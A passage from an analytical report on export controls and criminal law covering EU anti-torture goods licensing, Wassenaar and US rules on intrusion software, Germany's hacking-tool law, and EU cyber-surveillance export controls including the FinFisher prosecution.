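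In urgent cases the Commission can apply a change at once and repeal it if Parliament or the Council objects. Under the regulation, this procedure is meant for new goods that present a clear and immediate risk. The group of national experts that discusses the lists can consult exporters and others but must keep its discussions confidential.

Gang chains show how long a move between the lists can take:

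- **1957:** The UN approved standards for the treatment of prisoners, which included a rule against using chains as restraints.
- **January 2019:** The EU's regulation cited that rule and allowed member states to ban gang chains themselves, but at EU level it still only licensed most of them.
- **2024:** The European Commission consulted experts on a draft amendment but adopted none that year. Germany was still issuing licences in the category that covers shackles and gang chains, for Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.
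- **21 May 2025:** The Commission adopted the amendment that put gang chains on the banned list.
- **20 August 2025:** The ban took effect.

The ban came six years and seven months after the 2019 regulation. Only the last three months came after the Commission adopted its amendment, so the urgent procedure would have saved very little time. Most of the delay came before there was a final text to object to, even though the chains were not new and the regulation already contained the main argument against them.

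Other lists are updated even later. On 7 October 2025, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asked one of its steering committees to update the Council's two lists in line with the EU's, according to the website ECHR-CPT (2025). Amnesty International (2025) has already called for the EU to move shock batons, stun guns and other direct-contact shock devices to the banned list in a future revision.

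### Licences granted and refused

EU authorities approve nearly every application they decide. The European Commission's figures combine police equipment and execution drugs:

| Year | Licences granted | Applications refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 295 | 4 |
| 2018 | 231 | 5 |
| 2019 | 285 | 6 |
| 2020 | 247 | 23 |
| 2021 | 275 | 2 |
| 2022 | 246 | 9 |
| 2023 | 214 | 6 |
| 2024 | 248 | 2 |

Over the eight years they refused 57 of 2,098 applications, or just under 3 per cent. In 2024 the rate was below 1 per cent.

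A low refusal rate may mean that the system is lax, but it could also have two less worrying causes. Because Annex III has no general licence, many of the licences counted are for sales to low-risk buyers. Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Andorra and Japan together accounted for 79 of the 166 licences for police equipment in 2024. Exporters may also avoid applying for licences they expect to be refused, in which case the law would be preventing exports that are never recorded as refusals.

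In 2024 authorities granted one licence each for Iran and Iraq to receive portable irritant sprayers or similar equipment, but refused an application to send the same type of equipment to Chile. These decisions are hard to explain by the countries' general records on torture alone. The buyer in Iran may have been a police force or an embassy equipping its own guards. The published table gives the product, the destination and the issuing country, but not the buyer.

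The other export refused in 2024 was pentobarbital sodium for Israel. Authorities approved at least one other export of the same drug to Israel that year, so the refusal was probably because of the particular buyer or the paperwork. This is only one case, but it is better evidence than the totals are that officials sometimes consider more than the destination.

The number of licences is also a poor guide to the amount of equipment, since one licence might cover a dozen cans of spray or many thousands. Germany issued 179 of the 248 licences in 2024, so the EU's record mostly reflects German decisions. The European Commission's report says that seven member states granted licences. That matches the figures for police equipment alone, but the report's annexes list eleven states when the drugs are included.

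The European Commission acknowledges that the data are too thin for "substantiated conclusions". In December 2025 it finished a five-year review which, according to the Commission's summary, found that the regulation "continues to be fit for purpose". The licensing figures cannot support that finding, though the review may have had other evidence for it.

Member states could publish more. Authorities must, on request, give each other and the Commission the names of buyers and the grounds for decisions, but their public reports need only cover applications, goods, countries and outcomes. Even these reports can be hard to find. Emma Chandler, a University of Bristol intern at Omega, searched for several states' annual reports and reported finding none for many of them (*Uncovering the Limits of Transparency*, 2025). The regulation requires governments to publish a report, but many report to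 the Commission without making their report public.

### Banned goods on show in Paris

The banned list has no comparable statistics, because a company that obeys it leaves no record. Authorities reported that they granted no museum exceptions in 2024. Most of the evidence on compliance comes from campaigners who visit trade fairs.

In November 2025, researchers from Amnesty International France and the Omega Research Foundation found Chinese companies marketing banned equipment at Milipol, a large security fair in Paris. The organisers took measures against the companies, according to the Omega Research Foundation's *Milipol trade fair bans the presence of torture instruments on Chinese stands* (2025). The ban on displaying Annex II goods applies to all exhibitors in the EU, wherever they are based, so the rules already covered these companies, and the companies broke them.

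Amnesty International's *EU* (2017) had already listed a shock vest, electric ankle cuffs, weighted leg irons and a spiked arm guard among the equipment its researchers saw at Milipol that year. The fair's control office replied that it tried to monitor for such goods. In 2023 the organisers let investigators check the stands, who again found Chinese companies promoting banned tools, according to the Omega Research Foundation's *Omega Monitoring of French Trade Fair Triggers Precedent-Setting Intervention* (2024). The foundation's *Omega monitoring at Eurosatory highlights prohibited equipment and emerging risks* reports that organisers of Eurosatory, another French arms fair, removed a catalogue advertising a spiked arm shield and covered a poster of it after campaigners complained.

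These finds show that enforcement at the fairs was weak in at least three different years, and that outsiders noticed what the organisers had missed. They don't show how much banned equipment anyone sold. A catalogue in Paris may lead to an order that a factory in China ships to a prison in a third country. The EU can punish the advertisement but can't control that shipment.

Global Issues' *The World's Right-Handed and Left-Handed Torturers* (2025) reported that Edwards, in responding to the breaches at the 2025 fair, also repeated her call to ban several weapons that the EU only licenses, such as multi-barrel launchers. Better enforcement of the current banned list would not remove those weapons from the stands.

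### What the company count measures

The count of at least 335 companies in 54 countries comes from Edwards's *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on torture* (2023). Her team searched trade directories, marketing materials and company websites, according to the United Nations' *Annex 3 Report of the Special Rapporteur on Torture* (2023).

The count is good evidence that the equipment is easy to find, but weaker evidence that the EU's ban has failed. It includes companies that sell only in their own country, which no export rule would affect, and most of the companies are probably outside the EU's jurisdiction. The count also uses Edwards's banned list, which is longer than the EU's. More than half of the companies she counted made or promoted direct-contact shock weapons, and European companies may export most types of these weapons with a licence.

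A website can also advertise a product that the company rarely or never sells, while a manufacturer that deals privately with governments may not appear at all. We can't tell from the figure whether the trade has grown or shrunk, because no similar count exists from before 2006, when the EU's rules began. Just Security's *States Have an Opportunity to Lead on a Torture-Free Trade Treaty* puts the number of companies that make, promote or supply police equipment of all kinds in the thousands.

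### What the EU rules do not reach

Licensing, like the ban, applies only at the EU's outer border. A company in one member state can sell shock batons to a police force in another without a licence under the regulation, and the regulation doesn't govern how that force uses them. The legislators relied on national law to prevent torture inside the EU. National law sometimes fails to do so, which is partly why there are European prison inspectors.

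The rules also largely don't cover European citizens abroad. The regulation covers brokers who work from within the EU, so a French citizen who arranges a sale of thumbcuffs from an office in Dubai does not break its ban on brokering. The legislators told the Commission to consider, in its five-yearly reviews, whether the law should cover EU nationals abroad.

The regulation does not require anyone to visit a foreign buyer after export to check that it is keeping to the licence's conditions, such as those on resale. Penalties for breaking the rules vary because each member state sets its own, and they need only be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

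Finally, the regulation has no catch-all control, unlike the EU's rules on surveillance exports, and this matters for familiar products as well as new devices. Annex III covers portable shock weapons designed for riot control or self-protection, but electric cattle prods are designed for livestock. A farm supplier who knows that a foreign prison wants prods to use on detainees therefore needs no licence under the regulation. A prosecutor might still charge the supplier with complicity in torture, but would have to prove what the supplier knew, probably after the prison had used the prods. A customs officer who suspected how the prods would be used while the crate was still in port would have no power under the regulation to hold it.

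## Judging by design: export controls and criminal laws on hacking tools

Hacking software is harder to classify than leg cuffs. Licensing officials can see what cuffs do to a person, but a program that breaks into a computer works the same way whether or not the owner has agreed. Governments have tried export controls, which list hacking tools by their technical function, and criminal laws, which punish people who make or supply tools designed for crime. Both depend heavily on what a program's maker designed it to do.

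Attackers get into computers through vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Security companies also use exploits for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays a company to attack its systems and report the weaknesses before a criminal finds them.

### The entries of 2013

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to their common list of dual-use items. France and the United Kingdom had proposed the change, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update*. Wagner and Horth (2025), in *Digital technologies, human rights and global trade*, connect the change to outrage over reports that European companies had supplied surveillance technology to Iran, Syria, Egypt and Bahrain.

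The entries depend on the term "intrusion software", defined as a program specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat the protections that stop a device from running unsafe code. The program must also extract or change data, or make another program run instructions from outside. The members excluded debuggers and similar analysis tools, software that enforces copyright restrictions, and tracking software that owners install to find lost equipment.

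Having defined intrusion software, the members left it off the list. They mainly listed three things around it:

- systems, equipment and components specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- software specially designed to do the same
- technology for developing intrusion software

John King, a British export control official, explained in the Wassenaar Arrangement's slides *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017) why the list omits intrusion software itself. If the list included it, taking any infected device across a border could violate export controls. A journalist who flew abroad with spyware on her phone would be exporting a listed item without a licence. Intrusion software is also hard to describe because each piece is different. According to the slides, the entries do not cover samples of malicious software, for example,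 or the reports that researchers send to companies offering rewards for vulnerabilities.

Spyware platforms are easier to control through licensing. According to Just Security, the drafters wanted to curb exports of products such as FinFisher and tried to distinguish exploits from surveillance platforms, which take far more labour and supporting software to build. A company selling such a platform also has an identifiable customer, whom an official can examine.

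The technology entry did not fit this plan because it covered information for developing intrusion software itself. Security researchers exchange such information when they figure out how an attack works.

### One spyware platform and one testing tool

FinFisher was a product of Gamma International, a German company. Wagner and Horth report that the company's software was used against Ethiopian activist groups. A platform of this kind has two parts. One part hides from antivirus programs on the target's phone or computer and copies data. It meets the definition of intrusion software, which is not itself on the list. The customer keeps the other part, which prepares the hidden program, sends it to the target and gives it orders. These functions all match the wording of the 2013 entries. A company therefore needs a licence to sell the customer's part to a foreign police force, but police who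 later plant the hidden program on a phone in another country are not exporting a listed item.

Penetration testers use commercial software to prepare an exploit, get it past a client's defences, and then control the client's computer to show how far an attacker could go. These functions fit the same definition, so King's slides give two examples of controlled items, a malware toolkit for law enforcement and penetration-testing software. The tester has the client's permission, while the police do not ask their target for it. But the definition doesn't mention permission, and nobody could tell by examining the program whether its user has it.

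Testers also use many tools that the entries don't cover. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) lists, as examples, programs that map or record network traffic and scanners that find vulnerabilities without exploiting them. It adds that a testing tool falls outside the entries if it wasn't designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools. That excludes more tools than the definition does, because a program can also meet the definition by defeating protective measures. An exporter who used this answer would be relying more on the regulator's reading than on the text.

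### The American draft of 2015

EU member states had to control the new items from 31 December 2014. The United States moved more slowly. In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule for comment, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exemptions. BIS wrote that the entries covered penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, and that "technology" included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

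BIS planned to look favourably on exports to American subsidiaries in most countries, to commercial partners in allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would have considered other applications case by case, with human rights among the criteria. But it would have refused by default any item that had or supported rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides software deep inside a system, and a zero-day exploit uses a vulnerability that the product's maker doesn't yet know about. Security testers also look for unknown vulnerabilities, so the strictest policy would have applied to some of their tools as well as to spyware.

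American export law does not restrict published information, so under the draft, a researcher who found a flaw in a Japanese company's router could have posted instructions for exploiting it online without a licence. Oddly, she would probably have needed a licence to send the same instructions privately to the company so that it could repair the router first.

BIS received almost 300 comments. Many commenters argued that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the technology entry could cripple research. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the draft would directly affect his work and that it was still too broad and ambiguous despite BIS's published clarifications. Access Now, a digital rights group, attributed some of the confusion to the difference between what the definition describes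 and what the list controls.

The wording might cover even automatic updaters, which look somewhat like intrusion software because they get past protections that stop software from installing itself without the user's involvement. BIS said the entries did not cover them, because the listed software must be specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. An export lawyer welcomed that answer in Export Law Blog's *BIS Cybersecurity FAQs Reach the Right Result for All the Wrong Reasons*, but called the reasoning "dicey at best".

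Some critics of the draft wanted controls, including Privacy International, a British campaign group, which asked BIS to add limits based on end use and end user, with exceptions for particular items. It also wanted clearer Wassenaar wording to protect researchers in all member states. Wagner and Horth blame the backlash partly on the American draft, which they say went far beyond the agreed controls, and partly on the Wassenaar text.

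The members had added another entry in 2013, for systems that monitor internet traffic on a national or regional scale. The entry covers a system only if it has all of several functions, including searching for individuals and mapping their contacts. This entry drew far fewer comments in 2015. One likely reason is that most exporters can quickly see from a list of required functions that their product is not covered, although several commenters in 2021 found the entry complex.

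### The 2017 text and the American rule

BIS dropped the draft. American negotiators went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017, and by December 2017 the members had agreed to three changes. They replaced "operation" and "communication with" by "command and control", which better describes a platform that directs spyware than a program that merely exchanges data with it. They also excluded software that only provides basic updates and upgrades, and technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

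Both terms require a recipient who is responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the repair. The members therefore corrected their original test of design by adding an exemption based on use, which depends on who receives the information and why. A document about an exploit is exempt when it goes to the engineer who will repair the flaw, but it may need a licence when it goes to a stranger who wants to use the exploit.

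BIS put the revised entries into American law through an interim rule in the Federal Register (2021). The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS amended it in a final rule in the Federal Register (2022) that May. The main American addition was a licence exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. A licence exception lets a company export a listed item without applying, provided that it meets the conditions. Here the conditions depend on the buyer:

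- **Private buyers in most countries:** the exporter needs no licence.
- **Private buyers in countries that the United States restricts on national security grounds or under an arms embargo, such as China:** the exporter needs a licence unless the buyer is a bank, an insurer, a civilian medical institution or an American subsidiary, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
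- **Government buyers in a wider group of restricted countries:** the exporter needs a licence, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, such as sending tools to a national incident response team.
- **Anyone in an embargoed country:** the exception is not available.

Whoever the buyer is, the exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with an information system, or with the data on it, without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. This is the condition that separates the two products, because a penetration tester has permission and police who plant spyware on a suspect's phone do not. On a plain reading, then, a spyware company could not use the exception even to supply police in a friendly country. Some spyware may instead fall under an older American control on covert listening devices,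 which requires a licence for export to any country.

The table compares the three versions. The Wassenaar column shows only whether an item is listed, because each state decides on licensing. The entries for the 2015 draft assume a destination other than Canada.

| Activity | US draft, 2015 | Wassenaar text, 2017 | US rule, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a spyware platform to a foreign police force | Licence | Listed | Licence |
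| Selling exploit-launching test software, without encryption, to a private company in France | Licence | Listed | No licence |
| Selling the same software to a Chinese ministry | Licence | Listed | Licence |
| Privately sending a foreign manufacturer technology for exploiting a flaw, so that it can repair it | Licence | Not listed | No licence |
| Teaching unpublished exploit development to a private researcher in France, with no particular flaw to repair | Licence | Listed | No licence |
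| Sending someone an exploit by itself | Not covered | Not listed | Not covered |
| Publishing a testing tool for anyone to download | Not covered | Not listed | Not covered |

The American exception still leaves researchers with difficult cases. In one of BIS's examples, a security professional plans to train a corporate partner's staff in a restricted country to respond to cyberattacks. She can share controlled tools with them without a licence, but she needs one if a few government officials and their consultants also attend. A commenter on the 2021 rule warned that having to check researchers for government links would discourage cross-border cooperation. BIS accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check, and kept the requirement. Others objected that researchers often share information without a specific fix in mind. BIS did not change the definitions and offered guidance instead,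 saying that much of this information was never controlled.

Encryption complicates the rule further because a testing program with usable encryption generally stays under older entries for encryption products, which have their own licence exception. Commercial testing tools often encrypt their data, so many are outside the new hacking-tool entries. Under the 2021 rule, a company could have added encryption to a hacking tool and exported it under the encryption exception, which did not require the system owner's permission. BIS closed this route in May 2022 by adding a permission condition to that exception for the relevant tools.

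The rule has a larger gap for services. According to BIS, a tester who runs penetration-testing software from a US server against a client's computers abroad does not export the software. The regulations control the transfer of goods, software and technology, and the client receives none of them. An AI company that runs a model on US servers for a foreign customer could make a similar argument.

### Criminal laws that ban tools by purpose

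The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001 and has been in force since July 2004. Article 6 requires states to criminalise the production, sale and distribution of devices or programs designed or adapted primarily to commit one of the treaty's computer offences, such as illegal access. Whoever makes, sells or distributes the tool must also intend it to be used for such an offence. The article excludes cases without a criminal purpose, such as authorised testing or the protection of a computer system. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes the design requirement as a compromise that "will usually exclude dual-use devices".

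Germany implemented the treaty partly through section 202c of its criminal code, in force since August 2007. The section punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or supplying computer programs "whose purpose" is to commit such an offence. At first the maximum sentence was one year in prison. Legislators left out the treaty's word "primarily". The government's explanatory notes said that a program was covered if crime was one of its objective purposes, but the government later assured the upper house of parliament that dual-use tools were not covered. A parliamentary committee also said that courts should read the section in line with the treaty, as covering only programs designed primarily for crime.

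The magazine TecChannel tested the section within weeks. *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), by the law firm Feil Rechtsanwälte, reports that the magazine filed a criminal complaint against Germany's Federal Office for Information Security for promoting a password-cracking program. Administrators use such programs to find weak passwords before attackers do.

Several people challenged the section in Germany's Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, which ruled in *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). One ran a penetration-testing company. Its staff used ordinary analysis tools, but also programs from anonymous hacker forums, which their authors had probably written for break-ins. Another was a professor who gave security tools to his students and put them on his website for anyone to download. He knew that a few students had misused them.

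The court did not accept the complaints for a full decision because it concluded that the complainants did not risk the punishment they feared. Chaos Computer Club's *Das BVerfG und § 202c StGB* quotes the court as holding that a program falls under the section only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it for the listed offences, and if that intention is objectively visible. A prosecutor might look for evidence of the intention in the program's features or in how its maker advertised it. The section did not apply to most of the complainants' tools because they did not meet this test.

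Some of the forum programs probably did meet the test, and for these the court relied on the user's intention. According to the law journal HRRS's summary of the ruling, a tester may obtain even a program made for crime in order to check a system with its owner's consent. This applies even if other people visiting the same forum plainly have worse motives. German law therefore considers the maker's intention when judging the program and the defendant's when judging the crime.

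### Three design tests on the same tools

"Suitable for", "specially designed" and "primarily designed" are different tests rather than stricter and looser versions of one test. Suitability depends on what someone could do with a tool. The export test, "specially designed", depends on whether the maker built the tool for a technical function, in this case generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software. The Budapest test, "primarily designed", depends on whether the maker built it mainly to commit an offence, which is a matter of law as well as technology.

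| Tool | Suitable for a break-in? | Specially designed for the listed function? | Designed primarily for an offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware platform sold to police | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Testing program that launches hidden exploits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scanner that only reports vulnerabilities | Yes, as an aid | No | No |
| Spyware kit written for criminals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A suitability test would cover almost every tool that security testers use, and arguably the programming languages that attackers write in. The German government and the court rejected it. The export test covers the testing program and the spyware platform but not the scanner. The Budapest test doesn't cover the testing program, because its maker can point to clients who have agreed to be attacked.

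The Budapest test is weakest against the product that worried the Wassenaar members most. A company that sells spyware to governments can say it designed the product for lawful investigations, and police in some countries do legally hack suspects' devices. A prosecutor would have to show that the maker mainly intended illegal use, whereas a licensing official can refuse the sale because of who the buyer is, without proving a crime. The export control doesn't cover the spyware kit if its author publishes it for anyone to download, because the kit is then in the public domain, though the author may still be committing a crime.

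None of the four tools clearly meets the functional standard of the EU's anti-torture law, which is that an item has "no practical use other than" abuse. Even a kit written for criminals has a lawful use, because testers and antivirus companies study such programs to defend against them. This kind of study is routine for malicious software but unusual for an instrument like a thumbscrew. The German government accepted this lawful use when it defended section 202c, saying that a developer of security software who obtains malicious programs for that work is not preparing a crime.

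### What happened and what people predicted

The strongest claim in the American debate was that the controls would cripple security research. American experience cannot confirm or refute that prediction, because the draft it concerned never took effect. Europe would be a better place to look, because EU states had to apply the original technology entry for about three years before Wassenaar agreed the exemptions of 2017. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) found that many difficult problems remained in fitting offensive security tools into multilateral export controls. This judgement about the rules does not measure how much research they prevented.

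BIS's forecast of the cost is no more reliable. It predicted 170 additional licence applications a year and put the cost of the paperwork at $2,520. Of those applications, 120 corresponded to shipments that customs data had recorded in 2020 under existing categories. BIS had no shipment data for the new entries, so it estimated the other 50 by applying a series of assumptions to the value of American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services. This was a poor starting point because the regulations do not control services. The forecast also allows about half an hour for each application but leaves out the time a company spends working out whether it needs to apply.

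One commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, but BIS noted that nobody had supplied data or another estimate. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argued that the licence exception depended so much on the facts of each case that it would help only a narrow set of exports, while BIS expected the rule to have minimal impact. Both views date from before the rule took effect, and BIS repeated its forecast in the final version. The number of comments fell from almost 300 in 2015 to 12 in 2021, probably because the text was narrower, although some critics may have lost interest.

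The uneven timing, by contrast, is documented. EU states had to control these tools more than seven years before the American entries took effect. In the meantime, American companies faced no control written for intrusion software, although the encryption rules already covered many of their products. The national rules also differ in substance. Kim (2021) found that American, Chinese and EU controls on surveillance technology diverged from the Wassenaar text and from one another. China is not a Wassenaar member, but according to Wagner and Horth it enforces most of the Wassenaar list.

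In Germany, the uncertainty continued after the court tried to end it. According to a motion in a Bundestag (2013) inquiry, dated January 2013 and nearly four years after the ruling, security companies and universities were still unsure what the computer crime laws allowed. The motion called for a review of how the related offence of unauthorised access affected people who search for vulnerabilities. It is evidence of continuing worry, though it does not count abandoned projects. But a company deciding whether to let its staff download a suspicious program has to judge the risk in advance, and a ruling that depends on an anonymous author's intentions gives it only limited help.

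## Judging by use and user: surveillance exports and the case for banning spyware

Police can use the same phone-tracking system to find a kidnapper or to find out which official has been talking to a journalist. European law on surveillance exports therefore considers who is buying a product and why, as well as its design. The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which covers all dual-use exports and took effect in September 2021. The previous regulation generally required a licence for surveillance technology only if it was on the control list, but the new one also covers some unlisted products.

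The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use products "specially designed" for watching people without their knowledge. The products do this by monitoring or analysing the data in an information or telecommunication system, or by copying data out of it. Most of this equipment is legally dual-use because armies and intelligence services use it too. Under this regulation, unlike the anti-torture regulation, exporting includes sending software abroad electronically or making it available online to someone outside the EU.

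### What is on the list

Exporters need a licence for listed surveillance technology even if the buyer's purpose is entirely lawful. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which the European Commission published in October 2024, describe six listed kinds:

- interception systems for mobile networks, including devices that identify nearby phones and follow their movements
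- internet surveillance systems, which search the traffic of a large network and map people's contacts
- systems and software for generating, controlling or delivering intrusion software
- monitoring software, with which police analyse communications intercepted through a phone company
- code-breaking tools, which defeat encryption
- forensic tools, which get past the lock on a phone or computer and copy its data

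Some listed equipment is useful for spying but does not meet the definition of a cyber-surveillance item. A laser microphone, which picks up conversations from a distance, needs a licence, but the Council does not count it as cyber-surveillance.

### The catch-all for unlisted items

Article 5 of the regulation covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. Internal repression includes torture, arbitrary detention and disappearances. A violation can be serious without being widespread if it does enough harm to the people affected.

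An exporter needs a licence if the licensing authority tells it that the items "are or may be intended" for such a use. The exporter has to notify the authority only if it is aware that the items are intended for that use, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when an exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. The Czech Republic does this for unlisted items that might go into weapons programmes, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

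Under Article 5, a product's use matters only if the product was "specially designed" for covert surveillance, although officials call the article a catch-all control. The Council explains "specially designed" in two ways that don't quite match. It first says that an item qualifies if its features are suitable for covert surveillance and objectively enable it. It then concludes that covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's development, though the product may have other uses. The second test is much narrower, and an exporter who wants to avoid a licence will rely on it. A similar rule in the anti-torture regulation would not stop a farm supplier from knowingly selling cattle prods to a prison, because nobody designed the prods for use on people.

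### A facial-recognition sale

Suppose a Dutch company receives an order from the interior ministry of a country outside the EU. Facial recognition is not on the control list, so the company has to work out whether its product is an unlisted cyber-surveillance item. The answer depends on what it is selling:

| Product | Is it a cyber-surveillance item? |
|---|---|
| Street cameras alone | No, because they do not take data from an information or telecommunication system |
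| Software that checks travellers' faces against their passports | No, if the company designed it for authentication |
| General software that can search stored video for a face | Only if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its design |
| Cameras and software built together to follow chosen people without their knowledge | Probably |

Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) includes video surveillance among the technologies that Article 5 might cover, but the Council excludes cameras that film people in public places. Cameras can still be part of a larger system that meets the definition. The surveillance can also be covert even when the cameras are in plain sight, for example if the ministry uses traffic-control recordings for a purpose that passers-by don't know about.

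If the Dutch company is selling the fourth product, it must next consider what it knows about the ministry. The Council interprets "aware" as positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so a theoretical risk is not enough. The country's poor record on human rights is a reason to look more closely, but does not by itself create a duty to notify. A report that another government used similar software to pick out protesters does not create one either, although the Council counts it as a red flag. Other red flags include advertising the product for covert surveillance and a buyer with obvious links to a government that has committed serious violations.

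If the ministry asks in its order for a watchlist of opposition members so that police can detain them, the company clearly has a duty to notify the Dutch authority. Article 5 sets no deadline for the authority to decide whether to require a licence.

A company might avoid asking questions so that it learns nothing it has to report. The Council tries to prevent this by saying that awareness requires the exporter to take steps to find out about the risks. Human Rights Watch quotes a leaflet in which the German export authority warns that deliberately looking away may count as awareness. Both readings are sensible, but the Council's guidelines are not binding, and a prosecutor would have to show what a careful company would have discovered. Human Rights Watch also points out that reporting a customer is against the exporter's commercial interest.

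The third product in the table, face-search software, is a harder case for the law. A company could develop it for photo libraries and lost-property offices, then sell it to a ministry that openly plans to track dissidents. Under the "main purpose" test the software is not a cyber-surveillance item, so Article 5 does not apply even though the seller knows how the ministry will use it. The software might become a cyber-surveillance item if the company adapted it for the ministry. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of facial recognition inside the EU, but those bans do not put the software on the export control list.

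If one member state requires a licence under Article 5, it normally tells the others, which have 30 working days to review the information and can ask for up to 30 more. The Commission publishes the item, and where appropriate the destination, only if all member states agree that essentially identical sales should need a licence, so a single government can keep a product off the published list. SIPRI has described use of the catch-all as "limited to date". Exporters may not be reporting risky sales, or the control list may already cover most of what they sell. The United States has no equivalent and controls only listed items, according to the law firm Akin Gump's commentary, *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*.

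### Licences sought, granted and refused

The dual-use regulation only requires officials who receive an application to take "into account" the EU's common rules on arms exports, which require governments to refuse a sale if there is a clear risk of internal repression. The anti-torture regulation is stricter because it requires officials to refuse once there are reasonable grounds to expect abuse. Human Rights Watch considers the duty to take human rights into account too weak to stop dangerous exports.

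The latest figures, for 2024, come from the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). Member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. Of these applications, 233 concerned interception systems, 46 monitoring software and 18 intrusion software. Authorities granted 293 licences and refused 13, or about 4 per cent of the applications they decided. In 2023 they granted 330 and refused 20, or nearly 6 per cent.

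The refusal rate is close to the one for anti-torture goods and is just as hard to interpret. The surveillance figures are also less detailed. The Commission's anti-torture report links each product to its destination, while the surveillance report lists applications by type of item and, separately, by destination, and gives decisions only as EU-wide totals. A reader can learn that somebody applied to sell to a particular country, but not what they wanted to sell or whether they got permission.

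The Commission based this format on guidelines it issued in January 2024. It told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these items that more detail could reveal who they are. It also worries that foreign competitors could use the information to win sales that European authorities have refused. Human Rights Watch replies that the regulation requires the data to be public but does not require company names. The Commission's concern about identification is plausible, because a country may have only one maker of a product. That concern would justify delaying some details or merging a few small categories, but it hardly justifies hiding whether governments approved or refused sales to each destination.

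Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for the data they had sent to the Commission, and seven supplied it. Eight authorities, including two regional bodies in the same country, replied that they had reported no applications. The rest, including France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, refused or, in one case, did not reply.

The seven replies still made it possible to link some products to buyers. Poland had reported only one type of item for 2023 and no refusals, so Human Rights Watch could work out that Poland had licensed exports of interception systems to Rwanda. Rwandan authorities have used the spyware Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry answered that several agencies had assessed the sale and identified no risk that the goods would be used to violate human rights. The buyer is still unknown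 and may not have been an intelligence service. But finding no risk at all in selling interception equipment to Rwanda is hard to defend.

Bulgaria licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for export to Azerbaijan in 2022, after researchers documented surveillance of journalists there. The Bulgarian ministry said it does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments, but would not discuss the case. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) notes that a licence does not show that a company exported anything.

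Some exports never enter the statistics. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore noted that member states recorded no applications for forensic tools in 2024. Yet trade data cited by Human Rights Watch show the Swedish company MSAB selling such tools to India every year from 2023. MSAB's products can get past a phone's passcode and copy its messages, photos and call records. The Swedish authority explained that tools not specially designed for covert surveillance fall outside the definition. This has some logic, because suspects usually know when police have seized their phones. But the people who wrote to them do not, and a government looking for a journalist's sources can learn as much from a seized phone as from a hacked one.

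### FinFisher: moving the paperwork to Bulgaria

The FinFisher companies in Munich made FinSpy, which can locate a person, listen to calls and copy everything on a phone. When the EU began requiring export licences for such products at the start of 2015, FinFisher had customers in many countries outside the EU and its close allies. Munich prosecutors said the new requirement threatened FinFisher's existence, according to WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023).

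The prosecutors allege that the managers responded by moving the sales to another company on paper. In late January 2015 they signed a contract worth €5.04 million to supply Turkey with software, equipment and training. The contract named a Bulgarian company as the seller and a "General Directorate for Customs Control" in Ankara as the recipient, but no such directorate existed. The prosecutors say that the real customer was the Turkish secret service and that the managers in Munich ran the whole business.

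In 2017 visitors to a website that imitated a Turkish opposition campaign downloaded FinSpy spyware, thinking it was material from the campaign. Four organisations, including Reporters Without Borders, used technical analyses of the software in a criminal complaint in July 2019. According to ECCHR, a legal organisation in Berlin that joined the complaint, investigators searched offices in Germany and Romania in October 2020 and later seized the companies' accounts, and FinFisher filed for insolvency in March 2022. Prosecutors charged four managers in May 2023.

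ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023) states that Germany had not issued a single licence for surveillance software since 2015. Germany's licence requirement therefore worked as a ban, like the American licence requirement for spiked batons, but the company allegedly sold the software anyway. Unlike batons, software can be sent over the internet without passing through customs. Authorities learned of the sale mainly because outsiders recognised the program on a public website two and a half years after the contract.

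The case supports licensing in one respect, because prosecutors had to prove only that the managers deliberately exported a listed product without permission, not that they intended anyone to suffer. French prosecutors have had a harder task. In 2021, a Paris court indicted four executives of Amesys, later called Nexa Technologies, for complicity in torture over surveillance technology in Libya and Egypt. The executives deny the charges, and the cases were still open when Human Rights Watch published its report in May 2026.

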